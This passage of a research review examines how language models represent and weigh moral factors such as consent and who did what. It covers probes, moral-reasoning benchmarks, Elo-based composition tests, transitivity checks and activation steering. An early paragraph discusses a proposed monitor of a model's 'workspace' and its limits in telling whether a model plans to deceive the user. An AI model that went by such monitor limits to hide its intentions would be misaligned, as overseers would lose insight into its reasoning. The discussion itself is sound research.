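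Classifiers trained on the activations were mostly less than 60% accurate at telling whether two sentences gave people the same roles, where guessing would give 50%. One of BERT's attention heads did better, with 79%. But the models were small or old (the largest had 8 billion parameters), and the main tests could have missed information about roles in the activations at other words, because they used only one activation per sentence.

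Newer models did much better in Dawlah and colleagues' study, where linear probes identified people's roles almost perfectly from the full activations of three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. The study also tested the "workspace", a small part of the activation that researchers can translate into words. Others had proposed using it to monitor a model's unspoken reasoning. Probes on the workspace identified roles less accurately than probes on a random part of the same size. A monitor that reads only the workspace could therefore detect deception but fail to tell whether the model plans to deceive the user or vice versa.

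Neither study asked for moral verdicts. There seems to be no published test that exchanges consenter and refuser, or agent and victim, in nearly identical words and reports how a model's moral verdicts change. Several come close:

- *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) includes moral sentence pairs labelled "role reversal". In one, a judge accepts a gift to free an innocent or a guilty prisoner, which changes a description but leaves everyone's role the same.
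- Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, found that models often give more weight to a harm to others than to the same harm to oneself. This changes who suffers the harm, but it also changes the moral question, since people may take risks with their own health that they may not take with someone else's.
- *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) varied whether a victim had given prior consent. None of the models penalised victims for it, but the victim was the same person throughout.

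*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) reports that two legal models, SaulLM and BAI-Law, predicted court judgments accurately but based their predictions partly on the actions of the wrong person. The paper suggests that the models had learned to associate certain words, such as the names of weapons, with certain judgments, without working out who did what.

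In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), reversing the order of the two parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. The order should make no difference, but some of these changes may be random. For GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning, the winner changed in 17% of trials. In a simpler setup without arguments, the same model departed from its usual decision 7% of the time. At that rate, two runs on the same case would produce different decisions up to 13% of the time, even in the same order.

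The four stories about Ana and Ben would make a better test, because the correct verdict changes whenever the roles do. A researcher needs all four, since a model that classifies every injection of Ben as wrong would give the correct verdict on both stories in the top row.

### Whose consent a probe detects

A probe can perfectly separate texts that mention consent from texts that don't without distinguishing who consented. All four stories contain an agreement, so such a probe could give them all the same score. A researcher who then used it to predict whether the injected person had agreed would be right half the time, the same as guessing.

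Whether Ana agreed is a better training label for the probe than whether the injected person agreed. In these stories, the injected person's agreement always matches the verdict, so a probe trained on it might detect wrongness instead of consent. Ana agrees in one permissible story and one wrong one, and refuses in one of each, so the verdict doesn't predict her answer. Testing on names absent from training would show whether the probe works for other people.

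It also matters where the probe reads. Most language models process text from left to right, so in "Ana agrees", the activation at "Ana" can't contain her decision. At "agrees", the probe may detect only that someone agreed, and the researcher infers from the grammar that it was Ana. One solution is to end every story with a neutral sentence that mentions both people, such as "Ana and Ben went home", and read the activation at each name. Half the stories should introduce Ben first. Otherwise, Ana is always the first person, and a probe that tracks only the order of the decisions will seem to track people.

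## How models' verdicts weigh several factors

Once a model has identified that Ben refused the injection, it must still weigh his refusal against, say, the pain the injection would spare him. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) call the general difficulty *multidimensionality*. Many considerations, moral and non-moral, bear on a decision at once, and their importance depends on the context. A model can overlook a consideration or give it the wrong weight.

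### Finding the considerations

MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas, mainly tests whether models overlook considerations. For each dilemma, philosophers wrote a checklist of points that a good analysis would make. A language model then checks which of these points another model's essay makes. Strong models usually score between 60% and 75%.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that these scores make the models look worse than they are. Because an essay leaves things out, Zhu and Lazar also had the models write checklists, as the philosophers did. The table shows how much of the philosophers' checklists each model covered in its own checklists and in its essays, for the same 100 dilemmas.

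| Model | Checklists | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The models can evidently list most of the considerations that philosophers think of. However, the best models and small, old ones get similar checklist scores, so the test may be too easy. A model could score well by listing consent for every medical dilemma, whether or not consent is at issue. To show that a model found a consideration in the story, researchers would have to remove it and check that it also disappears from the model's list.

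Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 points that only the models made and 2,542 that only the philosophers made. About 45% of the models' extra points concerned what Zhu and Lazar call practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting both sides fairly, which are features of a good essay rather than of the situation. The models and the philosophers made similar numbers of extra points about consequences, but the philosophers made more about general duties and rights (101 against 31). Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the models' extra points may not be substantive moral considerations.

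They also claim to have evidence that models weigh considerations well. GPT-5.4 found and rewrote checklist items that were too specific, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. This altered 44% of the items and raised the average essay score from 70.9% to 89.3%. The models had therefore lost many points because of the original wording, though more general items are also easier to satisfy. Neither result is strong evidence about weighing, because an essay that mentions both Ben's refusal and his pain gets credit for both considerations, whether it concludes that the nurse should respect his refusal or override it.

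Written dilemmas also tend to state the relevant facts plainly, which does part of the work for the model. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared six models with people on standard vignettes, and then on new scenarios that bury the relevant facts among irrelevant details. The models generally did better than non-experts on the vignettes, but several did worse than people on the new scenarios. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, conclude from a survey of the field that researchers should test models on unfiltered information instead of curated dilemmas. (Lazar is an author of all three papers, so the optimistic and pessimistic findings don't come from opposing camps.)

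A model also has to give irrelevant details no weight. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short, irrelevant passages before moral scenarios. The passages described something pleasant, such as a picnic, something neutral, or something unpleasant, such as a foul smell. In one data set, the model chose between two actions, and many of the choices were easy, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run.

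On these easy choices, unpleasant passages lowered Llama-3.2 3B's average probability of choosing the right action by more than 30 percentage points compared with no passage. But every kind of passage lowered it, and the largest difference between unpleasant and neutral passages in any of the four models was a little over 10 points. Most of the 30-point drop was therefore due to the extra text rather than its emotional tone. GPT-4.1 changed much less, with no significant shift on two of the three data sets. Images had similar but weaker effects in the two small models that Shaw and colleagues tested with them. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that visual inputs change models' moral decisions.

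Llama-3.2 3B listed 81% of the philosophers' considerations in the table above. A model can evidently name the right considerations when asked and still change its answer to an easy choice when a paragraph of irrelevant text is added.

The distractors also suggest a check for experiments on moral factors. Changing "she agreed" to "she refused" may also make the story more unpleasant. If a model's verdict changes, the researcher should compare that change with the effect of adding an equally unpleasant but irrelevant detail.

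### Several factors in one act

Some earlier studies varied several factors of a single act, as Cushman did with people. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked models when it is acceptable to break a rule, such as the rule against cutting in line. Such exceptions are interactions between factors. Models of the time did poorly at this, and prompting them to go through the relevant considerations step by step improved their answers somewhat.

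In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected stories from 24 cognitive science papers and labelled the factors that each story varied. They then estimated how much each factor changed people's and models' answers. Newer models agreed with people more often overall but still weighed the factors quite differently. High agreement on verdicts is therefore weak evidence that a model weighs the factors as people do.

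The most systematic of these studies is *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which used a language model to write 50 scenarios with eight versions each. The versions varied whether a harm was a means to the agent's goal or a side effect, whether it was avoidable, and whether it resulted from an action or an omission. People, GPT-4 and Claude 2 all judged harm less permissible when it was a means and when it was avoidable. Whether the agent acted or failed to act had no clear effect.

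These average effects don't show whether the factors interact, for example whether avoidability matters more when the harm is a means to an end. GPT-4 and Claude 2 are also several generations old. The most detailed recent study of how models combine moral information covers much newer models, but it examines how they weigh separate acts by one person instead of several factors of one act.

### Two acts by one person

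Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, asked ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which of two people is morally better. In the first stage, they described each person by one act. They used 229 acts, each assigned to one of five moral foundations and one of five levels, from −2 (extreme harm) to +2 (exceptional virtue). In the second stage, they described each person by two acts. They chose 20 of the acts, one for each foundation at each level except 0, and used all 160 possible pairs from different foundations. They call the test the Moral Composition Arena, and an earlier version was called the Moral Trolley Arena.

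They turned the models' choices into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Every act or pair of acts starts at 1,000 points. After each comparison, the winner takes points from the loser, and it takes more if the win was unexpected. If a model has ratings for running into danger to save a stranger and for having drinks at work behind the boss's back, an additive rule predicts its rating of a person who did both. For each model, Zhang and colleagues fitted the line:

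rating of the pair = β × (rating of act 1 + rating of act 2) + α

On average, the sum of a model's ratings of two separate acts explained 73% of the variation in its ratings of a person who did both, ranging from 56% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 80% for Qwen3.5-Flash.

However, a good fit doesn't always mean that a model responds to the parts. *What makes the whole?* found that when models graded summaries, dialogues and essays, their scores for individual traits explained 76% to 93% of the variation in their overall scores. But when the researchers deliberately made one trait worse, models with a good fit were not always sensitive to that trait. This objection applies less to the Arena because the acts' ratings come from separate comparisons, so the model could not simply make its scores consistent with each other.

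Zhang and colleagues' results also provide little evidence about interactions like the one in the mole table. Consent changes what kind of act cutting someone is, but giving away a sandwich doesn't do that to throwing a cat across the room. A model could add up separate acts perfectly and still misjudge the effect of consent, or judge consent correctly and add up separate acts badly. Zhang and colleagues note that the design also can't distinguish adding from averaging, because every person in the second stage has exactly two acts.

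It is also unclear which question the models answered. The first version of *Every Act Has Its Price* says that they had to decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save, while the revised version says that they had to decide who is morally better. The two versions differ in the same way about what the human participants had to decide. Yet both report 29,134 choices and the same main results to the decimal place, so at least one of the descriptions must be wrong. The difference matters because someone can think that Ana is a slightly better person than Ben without thinking that this is a reason to save her life instead of his. Cushman's results also show that the weight of a factor depends on the question.

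### Whether the models compress moral value

The slope β averaged 0.862 and was below 1 in every model. For three reasons, this only weakly supports the paper's original conclusion, in its first version, that models "compress" moral evidence, so that two acts together count for less than their sum.

The first is noise in the ratings of the single acts. Each act took part in only about 15 comparisons, so its rating is partly luck. In a regression, random error in the variable used for prediction makes the line flatter. If V is the variance of the true sums and N is the variance of the error in them, the measured slope is about:

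true slope × V / (V + N)

If the true slope is 1 and N is 16% of V, the measured slope is 1/1.16, or 0.862. An error with a standard deviation 40% as large as that of the true sums would therefore produce the whole effect, even in a model that adds perfectly.

The two sets of ratings may also have different scales, because a rating depends partly on the number of comparisons. A pair that wins every comparison against opponents rated 1,000 reaches about 1,180 points after 15 comparisons and about 1,280 after 30. With twice as many comparisons of pairs, the pairs' ratings would probably have spread further apart and made the slope steeper, without any change in the models' judgments.

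More fundamentally, choices may contain no information about compression. If one judge adds the values of a person's two acts and another halves that sum, the second judge compresses heavily. But if both always choose the person with the higher total, they make the same choices and produce the same ratings. When the judges are less consistent, halving the totals brings close choices nearer to 50–50, but a model that finds two acts harder to assess than one would show the same pattern without compressing anything.

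In the revised version, Zhang and colleagues partly address this by running the same procedure on an artificial judge that adds the acts' values exactly. Its average slope was 0.973 instead of 1, and correcting for this raises the models' average slope from 0.862 to 0.889. But the artificial judge always chooses the higher total, while the models' choices are partly random, so the correction doesn't account for the noise that this randomness adds to the ratings.

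Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch, saying that the corrected slopes describe compression on the Elo scales and do not estimate how the model itself combines values. They also dropped "compressed" from the title, although they still call the pairs' ratings compressed in the conclusion. The ratings are compressed, but this isn't evidence of compression in the models' moral judgments.

### One great good or two small ones

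Comparing pairs with equal sums avoids most of these problems. Zhang and colleagues compared 20 pairs of actions with levels of +2 and −1 to 10 pairs in which both actions had a level of +1. In a pair of the first kind, someone might pull a stranger and their infant from a burning car but also have drinks with a colleague during work hours. In a pair of the second kind, someone might give a homeless person a sandwich and tell a server about a mistake in the bill.

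| | Great good and small wrong | Two small goods |
|---|---|---|
| Average sum of the acts' ratings | 2,119.0 | 2,120.1 |
| Average rating of the pair | 1,098.4 | 1,063.4 |

If the models added the acts' ratings, they would rate the two groups about equally. Instead, all ten models rated the group with a great good and a small wrong higher, by 35 points on average. A flatter slope can't explain this gap, because any straight line through the sums predicts nearly equal ratings for the two groups.

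The effect is modest. A lead of 35 points amounts to between one and two extra wins out of 15 comparisons. Winning a comparison instead of losing it immediately raises a rating by 32 points, but later comparisons partly undo that increase.

The difference also persisted in several checks. It was 36.9 points when three human annotators replaced the original levels with their own. It was 35.4 when Zhang and colleagues allowed the pair's rating to be a curved function of the sum, and 40.1 when they compared only pairs with sums within 20 points of each other. The 95% confidence intervals for all of these exclude zero, but they account only for noise in the models' choices, not for how the results might change with a different set of acts.

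That limitation is important because all the results depend on 20 acts. The five "small goods" include reading Memorial Day posts about veterans, which is hardly a good deed, and volunteering to treat contagious patients in a deadly epidemic, which is a much larger one. One of the "small wrongs" is offering sex to anyone who buys you a drink in a gay bar, which many people wouldn't consider wrong. The limitation also applies to the finding that people with a loyalty act got about 10 points more than predicted and people with a care act about 9 points less. The great good for loyalty is rescuing persecuted people from deportation, so the result may reflect that act rather than loyalty in general.

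A judge who adds perfectly could also show the same 35-point effect. Suppose the judge values the great good at 10, a small good at 4 and a small wrong at −1. The great good with the small wrong totals 9, and the two small goods total 8, so the judge prefers the first pair. Now suppose 15 comparisons are too few for the great good's rating to rise as far as it should, and the ratings are 1,130, 1,060 and 990. The ratings in each pair then sum to 2,120, and a researcher who sees only the ratings will think the judge gives a bonus for the great good.

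Zhang and colleagues partly tested for this by dropping acts that had won or lost every comparison, since their ratings are the most likely to understate how good or bad they are. If these ratings were the main cause of the effect, we would expect it to shrink, but it grew to 42.6 points. Acts that lost only one or two comparisons could still have the same problem to a lesser degree. A better test would be to give the artificial judge more extreme values for the great goods and terrible wrongs, let it add them exactly, and see whether the effect appears. For now, the result is good evidence that the models do not add Elo ratings, but weaker evidence that they do not add values of any kind.

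Another test would avoid the rating scale. If a model adds up the values of a person's acts, its preference between two acts should not depend on a third act that both people did. It should prefer someone who saved a stranger to someone who gave away a sandwich, whether both also enforced a rule or both also took bribes. A reversal would rule out addition on any scale. The Arena never compared people who shared an act, so it provides no direct evidence on this.

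Zhang and colleagues also asked 25 people to make ten of the comparisons between pairs. In five, the sums of the ratings clearly differed, and people chose the same person as the models 91% of the time. The other five compared a great good and a small wrong with two small goods. People agreed with the models on these only 62% of the time (95% confidence interval: 49% to 76%), although a majority agreed with the models' choice in each comparison.

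All ten models ranked the same person higher in all five of these comparisons. The models may look more unanimous than people partly because Zhang and colleagues counted individual votes for people but compared ratings for models, and that comparison counts a small lead the same as a large one. A model could also learn to give the most common answer, and would then choose the great good every time even if 40% of people disagree.

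The models' ratings of the 160 pairs have an average correlation of 0.94, mostly because the models agree about the single acts. The parts of the ratings that the sums don't explain have a correlation of 0.57, so the models also share some of their departures from addition. These departures may come from how the models judge or from how the Arena measures their judgments.

### Whether there is one scale

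Elo ratings assume that a model's choices reflect a single number for each act. If a model chooses act A as worse than B, B as worse than C, and C as worse than A, no set of numbers can represent its choices. Choices without such cycles are *transitive*. A cycle can't be detected from the ratings alone, because three acts that each beat one of the others all end up close to 1,000 points, as they would if the model treated them as equally good.

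Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested directly for transitivity. They described acts that each violate one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Seven acts make 21 pairs, and the model had to say which act in each pair was morally worse. They used six sets of acts, ranging from more to less severe, and presented each pair in both orders. With five models, this gave 60 sets of 21 choices.

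The models answered with a single number, "1" or "2", without reasoning first. Wasson and colleagues read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of estimating it from repeated trials. They then checked each set of choices against three standards.

| Standard | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking, which the model follows at least 50% of the time for every pair | 36 of 60 |
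| One ranking, which the model follows at least 90% of the time for every pair | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings, with one drawn at random for each choice | 13 of 60 |

The third standard allows some cycles that the first rules out. Suppose a model draws equally often from the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. It will then rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, each two thirds of the time. No single ranking fits these choices, but the third standard accepts them because a mixture of rankings does. Even with the third standard included, at least 11 of the 60 sets met none of the standards.

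GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the first standard in 10 of its 12 sets and the second in six. DeepSeek V3.2 met the first in nine and the second in none, so its verdicts usually followed a ranking, but not strictly.

Wasson and colleagues conclude that models' moral choices often lack the structure that weighing values would require. But they found that 60% of the sets of 21 choices fit a single ranking, whereas only 0.24% would if the direction of each choice were random. The standard is also strict, because one choice at 49% instead of 51% can create a cycle even if the other 20 fit a ranking. The failures are therefore compatible with a model that has a rough scale and is inconsistent about close cases.

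More worryingly, reversing the order of every pair changed the ranking, or which choices formed cycles, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of these cases, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and second from last in the other. Order effects also mean that fitting a ranking isn't always a good sign. If the researcher always presents the principles in the order of a fixed list, a model that always chooses the first option will produce a perfectly transitive ranking that matches the list.

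When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 of its sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of these models, the average ranking did not match the ranking in any individual set. Wasson and colleagues call the average ranking an artifact of averaging. That may be too harsh, since averaging over both orders of the options is a sensible way to remove a preference for the first option, and averaging over different acts can reveal a weak tendency that they share. But a ranking that appears in none of the individual sets poorly predicts what the model will choose in the next case.

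The average ranking also may not reflect principles. People had rated the examples of physical harm as more severe than the examples of disloyalty in all six sets, so a model that judged only how severe each act was could produce the same ranking.

Transitivity, unlike additivity, is compatible with interactions between moral factors. A model that follows the mole table perfectly gives each act a definite score, so its choices are transitive even though consent and cutting interact. A cycle in a model's choices therefore counts against any rule that gives each act a fixed score. One could arise if the weights depend on which acts are being compared, for example if a model gives most weight to harm when one act is violent and to fairness when neither is. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) found a related instability in nine models, whose favoured values shifted as a dilemma escalated.

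The two studies seem to disagree about whether models have a scale of moral value, but they tested very different ranges of acts. The acts in Zhang and colleagues' pairs ranged from rescuing an infant to abusing children, so even a rough scale would predict most of the choices. Wasson and colleagues grouped acts of similar severity, where a small preference for one position or wording can decide the answer. They also turned reasoning off, while Zhang and colleagues left each model on its default setting. A model's verdict on a new combination of moral factors is therefore likely to be most reliable when the case is far from the boundary between right and wrong. For cases closer to the boundary, a change in the verdict is informative only if it is larger than the change from swapping the order of the options.

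## Changing factors inside the model and testing new combinations

Rewording a story shows whether a model's verdict responds to a moral factor, but not which part of its activations produces the response. A probe can locate a factor in the activations without showing whether the model uses it to reach the verdict. Suppose the first number of an activation encodes the cut, the second encodes missing consent, and later layers compute the verdict from the first number alone. A probe on the second number will detect missing consent perfectly, but changing that number won't change the verdict. To find out whether a model uses the encoding a probe finds, researchers have to change that encoding and observe the verdict.

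### Swapping activations between matched stories

Steering adds a direction to the activations, and adding too much of it can produce activations that no real text would. Swapping avoids this by copying activations from another story. For example, a researcher runs the model on a story where a patient agreed to an operation and on one where the same operation was done after the patient refused. At one layer, the researcher replaces the activation at "agreed" with the one at "refused" and lets the model continue. If the model's verdict changes to "wrong", it depends on something in that activation. Feng and Steinhardt and Prakash and colleagues used the same idea in their binding experiments.

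A swap in a late layer may carry over the verdict instead of the refusal. The mole table offers a way to rule this out, which is to take the missing consent from the uninvited look. Both the look and the agreed operation are permissible, so if the combination comes out as wrong, the model can't have copied that verdict from either story. The researcher must avoid copying the look as well, and can do so by swapping only the amount along the missing-consent direction v, which has length 1:

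h_new = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

Here h is the activation for the agreed operation and h′ is the activation for the uninvited look. If cutting moves the activation by (1, 0) and missing consent moves it by (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is the activation for the unconsented operation. If missing consent instead moves it by (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier example of interference, the result is (1.24, 0.32), which is 40% of the way from the agreed operation to the unconsented one at (1.6, 0.8).

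A swap that has no effect is hard to interpret, because the directions may overlap or the model may already have copied the refusal to other words. In some layers, Prakash and colleagues had to replace activations in two places before the answer changed.

### Contextual MoralChoice

Yu and colleagues' steering with moral foundations changed models' answers to questionnaires. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, steered verdicts on particular dilemmas. They began with 680 ambiguous dilemmas from an existing collection, in which a character can follow a moral rule or break it for some benefit. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. GPT-4o rewrote the dilemmas in up to three ways:

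- consequentialist: the text spells out the benefit of breaking the rule
- emotional: the text vividly describes the suffering that breaking the rule would relieve
- relational: the person affected is someone close, so the hostages become "your family"

The data set, Contextual MoralChoice, had 302 dilemmas after a manual review, 108 of them with all three variations. Sauter and Schirmer gave the dilemmas to 22 models, asking about each version 60 times with different question formats and both orders of the options. They measured how much each variation raised the probability that a model would choose to break the rule.

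In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule. The variations made nearly all the models more willing to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Turning on reasoning in GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B made little difference, except that Qwen's consequentialist shift fell from 17.5 points to 11.6.

Some of these shifts may have nothing to do with morality. All three variations favour breaking the rule, and Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not include a control condition with morally irrelevant changes. Shaw and colleagues found that irrelevant text alone could change a small model's choices considerably. The consequentialist variation mostly emphasises a benefit the dilemma already implies, so it changes how prominent a factor is more than whether it is present.

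Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, showing each person one version of each. The table gives the average shifts in percentage points, with the models' figures averaged over the 108 dilemmas that have every variation.

| Variation | 22 models | People | 95% interval for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 10 | 8.3 | 4 to 13 |
| Emotional | 6 | 10.5 | 4 to 18 |
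| Relational | 5 | 12.2 | 5 to 19 |

The models responded most to consequences and people responded most to relationships, though the intervals for people overlap so much that the order of the factors is uncertain for them. The instructions also told people to follow their first intuition, which may have reduced the influence of consequences.

A model can agree with people about the original dilemmas but respond differently to the variations. GPT-4o mini agreed with people most often on the originals, at 65%. OpenHermes, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, agreed on only 35%, but its consequentialist and emotional shifts followed people's more closely, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.61 across dilemmas.

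The low correlations between model and human shifts are weak evidence that models and people respond to different things, because the comparison is noisy. Only about 33 people saw each version of a dilemma, so the human shift for a single dilemma has a standard error of about 12 points, as large as the average shift. Even a model that responded exactly as people do would show an imperfect correlation. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to be clearly different from zero, and only 6 of the study's 66 correlations exceed that.

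More importantly for compositional generalization, each variation changes only one thing, which Sauter and Schirmer say "precludes the study of interaction effects". For any two variations, the data set includes the original dilemma and each variation alone, but not both together. For example, no dilemma both makes the hostages your family and states how many lives killing the leader would save. The study shows that models respond to single changes, but it doesn't test how they combine them.

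### Steering the response to context

Sauter and Schirmer steered one model, Llama-3.1 8B. For each variation, they subtracted the activation for the original dilemma from the activation for the varied one, then took a weighted average of these differences over 106 dilemmas. They gave more weight to dilemmas where the variation made the model more willing to break the rule, and none to those where it had no effect or the opposite effect. They added between −5 and 5 times the resulting direction at every token, then rescaled each activation to its original length. They tested the directions on 32 other dilemmas.

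The table shows the effects in percentage points, from straight lines that Sauter and Schirmer fitted to the results.

| Variation | Shift without steering | Effect per unit, varied dilemmas | Effect per unit, original dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 8.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Emotional | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Relational | 5.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Subtracting five units was enough to cancel the average shift for every variation. This shows that the directions affect verdicts, which a probe could not have shown.

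It is less clear what the directions represent. Sauter and Schirmer describe them as controlling the model's sensitivity to context, but each has about the same effect whether or not the context is in the text. The relational direction may add something like "this is your family" to any dilemma, or it may make the model more willing to break rules. The weighting favours the second possibility, because it selects the dilemmas where the verdict changed. One test would be to steer the model on dilemmas where breaking the rule does nothing for the person affected. A direction for family ties should have little effect there, while a direction for rule-breaking should work as before.

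As a side effect, steering lowered average scores on tests of general knowledge, language and ethics by only 1 to 3 points. But subtracting five units of the emotional direction reduced accuracy on everyday moral judgments, one part of the ethics test, from 70.8% to 58.6%. Two other parts stayed at about 50% at every steering strength, roughly the score expected from guessing, so they couldn't have shown any damage.

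The choice of layer gives a small example of information that a probe can decode without the model using it. Sauter and Schirmer generally steered at the layer where a probe best distinguished the original dilemmas from the varied ones. For the consequentialist variation, that layer was deep, but steering there was ineffective in preliminary tests, so they used a middle layer where the probe was slightly less accurate.

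### When steering works

Steering often works on average but has no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on particular texts. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 kinds of behaviour in Llama-2 7B and found that steering was more reliable when the differences between matched activations pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the steering direction. Different prompts produced noticeably different directions for the same behaviour, yet these directions performed about equally well overall. A low cosine similarity between two consent directions would therefore not prove that one of them is useless.

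In Sauter and Schirmer's data, the difference vectors from pairs of dilemmas had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.20 for the consequentialist and emotional variations and 0.13 for the relational one. The relational direction also had the smallest effect per unit, as expected from Braun's result, but three directions are too few to establish a pattern.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested several predictors on six models and 38 multiple-choice data sets. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio:

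SNR = (distance between the two groups' averages)² / (variance within the first group + variance within the second)

Each variance is summed over all the numbers in an activation. This ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly steering changed the model's answers. In simulated data, where the true direction is known, it closely tracked how well the estimated direction matched the true one (0.91) but not how much the underlying features overlapped (−0.01). Poor steering may therefore often mean that researchers have found the wrong direction, and better stories could fix this. The results for real models are only correlations, though, so the ratio may not be what causes steering to work.

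Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, are less optimistic about steering individual texts. For each text, they consider the ideal change from its current activation to one that would express the target concept fluently. A steering vector estimated from many texts has one part parallel to this change and another perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part can help or hinder steering, depending on which other concepts are involved. They prove, under their hypothesis, that the ideal change and the steering vector together don't reliably determine whether it will help or hinder. The hypothesis is named for a cylinder whose axis is the ideal change, with helpful and unhelpful sectors around it.

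In experiments with 100 concepts, shrinking the orthogonal component made the target concept appear later but kept the output coherent for longer. Texts with similar ideal changes did not need similar amounts of steering before the concept appeared (correlation −0.034). The hypothesis predicts this, but the result rules out only one way of predicting the outcome, and another measurement might do better.

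These findings are compatible, because the signal-to-noise ratio predicts the average effect over a data set, while the cylinder concerns single texts. A researcher who steers the missing-consent factor in one story and sees no change has therefore learned little. The experiment needs many stories, and its result is the average effect and how much the effect varies from story to story.

### Two directions at once

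A researcher can test whether a model combines factors by steering two of them together. Most evidence on joint steering comes from harmless stylistic features. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) steered two models towards two writing traits at once, such as using similes and writing like a children's book. GPT-4.1 mini scored how strongly each trait appeared and how coherent the text was, each from 0 to 100. The table shows two of the methods.

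| Model | How the directions were combined | Average trait score | Change from steering one trait | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | overlap removed, then added | 46.8 | −28.5 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | set to equal length, then averaged | 56.4 | −20.1 | 75.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | overlap removed, then added | 56.5 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | set to equal length, then averaged | 49.2 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

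Scores fell by 15.7 to 40.1 points across all the methods. Part of the drop may come from averaging two directions, which halves the strength of each. But scores also fell when the researchers added each direction at full strength in its own layer, by 26.6 points in Qwen and 18.9 in Llama.

*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline with five tones of conversation, such as casual and cautious. Its measure of balanced gain is positive only if every target tone gets stronger. In Llama-3.2 3B, plain addition scored 2.52 for one tone, 0.44 for two and −0.13 for three. Some directions conflicted (the cosine between concise and expert was −0.45), while others were partly redundant (0.46 between casual and empathetic). The paper's own method, which rotates the activation towards all the tones together, did better but still fell to 0.02 with three.

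One paper, *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026), instead reports that adding directions together works reliably when each is added at the right layer and strength. Subbiah and colleagues used a similar method, with each direction at a separate layer, but it still weakened both traits, so success may depend on which attributes researchers combine.

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that removing the overlap between directions makes joint steering more robust but doesn't eliminate interference. Warmth and sycophancy remained hard to separate, probably because some training texts showed both. Harm and missing consent could easily have the same problem, since stories about assault contain both.

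For moral factors, removing the overlap can also be a mistake. In the earlier example of interference, the unconsented operation is at the plain sum of the two steps, (1.6, 0.8). Removing the overlap puts the steered activation at (1, 0.8) instead, which matches none of the four stories. If the aim is to imitate a real combination, the plain sum is the right place to start.

Two literature searches on joint steering found studies of tone, style, language and personality, but none that steered two moral factors together. The searches did not cover experiments that withhold combinations of moral factors, so someone may already have run a test like the one below.

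### A test with 16 cells

A direct test could cross four yes-or-no factors: harm, consent, bad intent and unfairness. In a dental version, the dentist either pulls a tooth or just looks at it, the patient has agreed or refused, the dentist wants to help the patient or to settle a grudge, and the dentist charges the usual price or double. That makes 16 combinations, so 40 settings, including dentistry, would give 640 stories. If 1,000 people each rated the wrongness of 16 stories, every story would have 25 ratings.

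In some cells, changing one factor may also change another. For example, a patient who agrees to an extraction without knowing about the grudge may not have given valid consent, so changing the intent could also change the consent. Raters should therefore also say whether each factor is present, and the researcher should rewrite stories where one factor affects how raters perceive another.

The researcher then fits a *readout*, a linear model that predicts people's wrongness ratings from a language model's activations. There are two ways to withhold cells:

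- Withhold one cell, such as harm with consent, good intent and a fair price. The other 15 cells still contain every pair of factor values.
- Withhold all four cells that have both harm and consent. The other 12 contain harm and consent separately but never together.

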